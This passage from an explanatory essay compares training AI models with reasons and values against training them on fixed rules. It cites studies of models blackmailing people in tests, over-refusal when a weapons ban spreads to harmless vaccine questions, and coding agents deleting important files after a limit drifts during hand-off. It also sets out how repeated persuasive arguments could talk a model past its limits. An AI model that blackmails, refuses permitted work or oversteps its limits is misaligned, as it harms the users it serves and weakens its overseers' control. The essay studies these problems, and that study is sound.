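| More examples with values | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples without reasons showed the right action every time but had little effect. Adding the reasons worked far better, even when the researchers gave each version the same number of examples. The advice in the last row was also effective, although the AI giving it never faces a temptation of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

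Another drawback of training on situations like the test was that it made misbehaviour rarer on the test, but not in separate audits of other kinds. A developer who relied on this training would have lost a warning sign without making the model much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

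These results are good evidence for giving a model reasons, but weaker evidence for the constitution's warning about narrow rules. Even training on examples without reasons lowered the rate of misbehaviour, from 22% to 15%, and none of the training made Claude follow a rule against a user's interests. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the therapist rule alone and another on the rule with its reasons and exceptions, then compare how they answer questions about contracts and rashes.

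### How far training spreads

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports nearly the opposite for one of OpenAI's models. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs had some effect on tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

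The two companies used different documents and models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may not work the same way elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) is also cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside Claude. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

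The constitution's warning and its remedy both depend on lessons spreading from the situations where a model learns them to others. If lessons about character usually don't spread, the therapist rule is less dangerous than Askell and colleagues fear, but teaching good values also achieves less than they hope. In the evidence so far, some lessons spread and others don't, and researchers can't reliably predict which will. An engineer can calculate where a safety filter will stop a robot, but developers still have to train a language model and test it to find out how a rule affects its character, and they may not know what to test for.

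### Values within firm boundaries

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI also moved towards values when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five of them. These are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

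Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Spec keeps firm safety boundaries rather than leaving everything to judgment. It also keeps a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new passage explains how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what someone wants.

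Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that the answers to many of the new examples already follow from several principles, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If this is right, it matters more for a document built on values than for a list of rules, because a reader can apply "never do X" without an example but needs to see a difficult choice to learn how to weigh care against honesty.

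Both companies keep some fixed rules for good reasons. Askell and colleagues write that rules let people see in advance what the model will do, make violations easier to identify, and don't require anyone to trust the model's good sense. Rules also make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Anthropic also acknowledges that specific rules and bright lines can make models more predictable, in its post introducing the constitution.

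The point about manipulation is especially strong for a model that talks to millions of people. Suppose that a model decides each case on its merits, and that a clever argument has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading it to help with something terrible. Someone who tries 1,000 different arguments succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

A model that never treats the matter as open to argument would not have this weakness, though imperfect training would leave a real model with some of it. The constitution therefore includes a few hard constraints, which Claude should keep even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

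In an explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI makes a different argument against relying on a model's own values. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry about power. But OpenAI also has to decide where the firm boundaries lie, so the chain of command limits the company's influence without removing it.

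Askell and colleagues recommend rules where errors are severe, where the model's judgment may not be reliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. A ban on helping to make biological weapons meets all three conditions, and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for an exception, whereas the therapist rule meets none of them well and has many exceptions. The weapons ban can still cause over-refusal if the model extends it to a student's questions about vaccines, so developers also have to test how the model handles harmless requests on related topics.

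### Rules that get lost on the way

A fixed rule makes an agent's behaviour predictable only to the extent that the agent retains the rule. Language models increasingly work in teams, in which one agent summarises a task and hands part of it to another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a limit can stop being effective as agents pass on a task, which it calls constraint drift. In its example, a user forbids a team of coding agents to delete files outside one folder. A summary turns this into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files, and the next agent follows that instruction and deletes something important.

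Each agent may seem to obey, and the final answer may look fine, so Li and colleagues want to move the rule out of the conversation and into a separate program. The program would store the rule in a form that agents can't alter, with a version number and a scope, and check every critical action against it beforehand. An agent that tried to delete a test file would fail the check, whatever was in its summary of the task. Like the safety filters on robots, the program comes with a proof, which assumes that every critical action passes through the program and that somebody has translated each rule into a correct test.

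The translation brings back the specification problem, since a test that blocks all deletions outside the folder will also block the removal of a leaked password. When an action's effect is uncertain, Li and colleagues propose that the program repair the action, try it in an isolated copy of the system, or refer it to someone with more authority. A company running thousands of agents would then need enough people to answer these referrals, as Waymo did when the traffic signals went dark.
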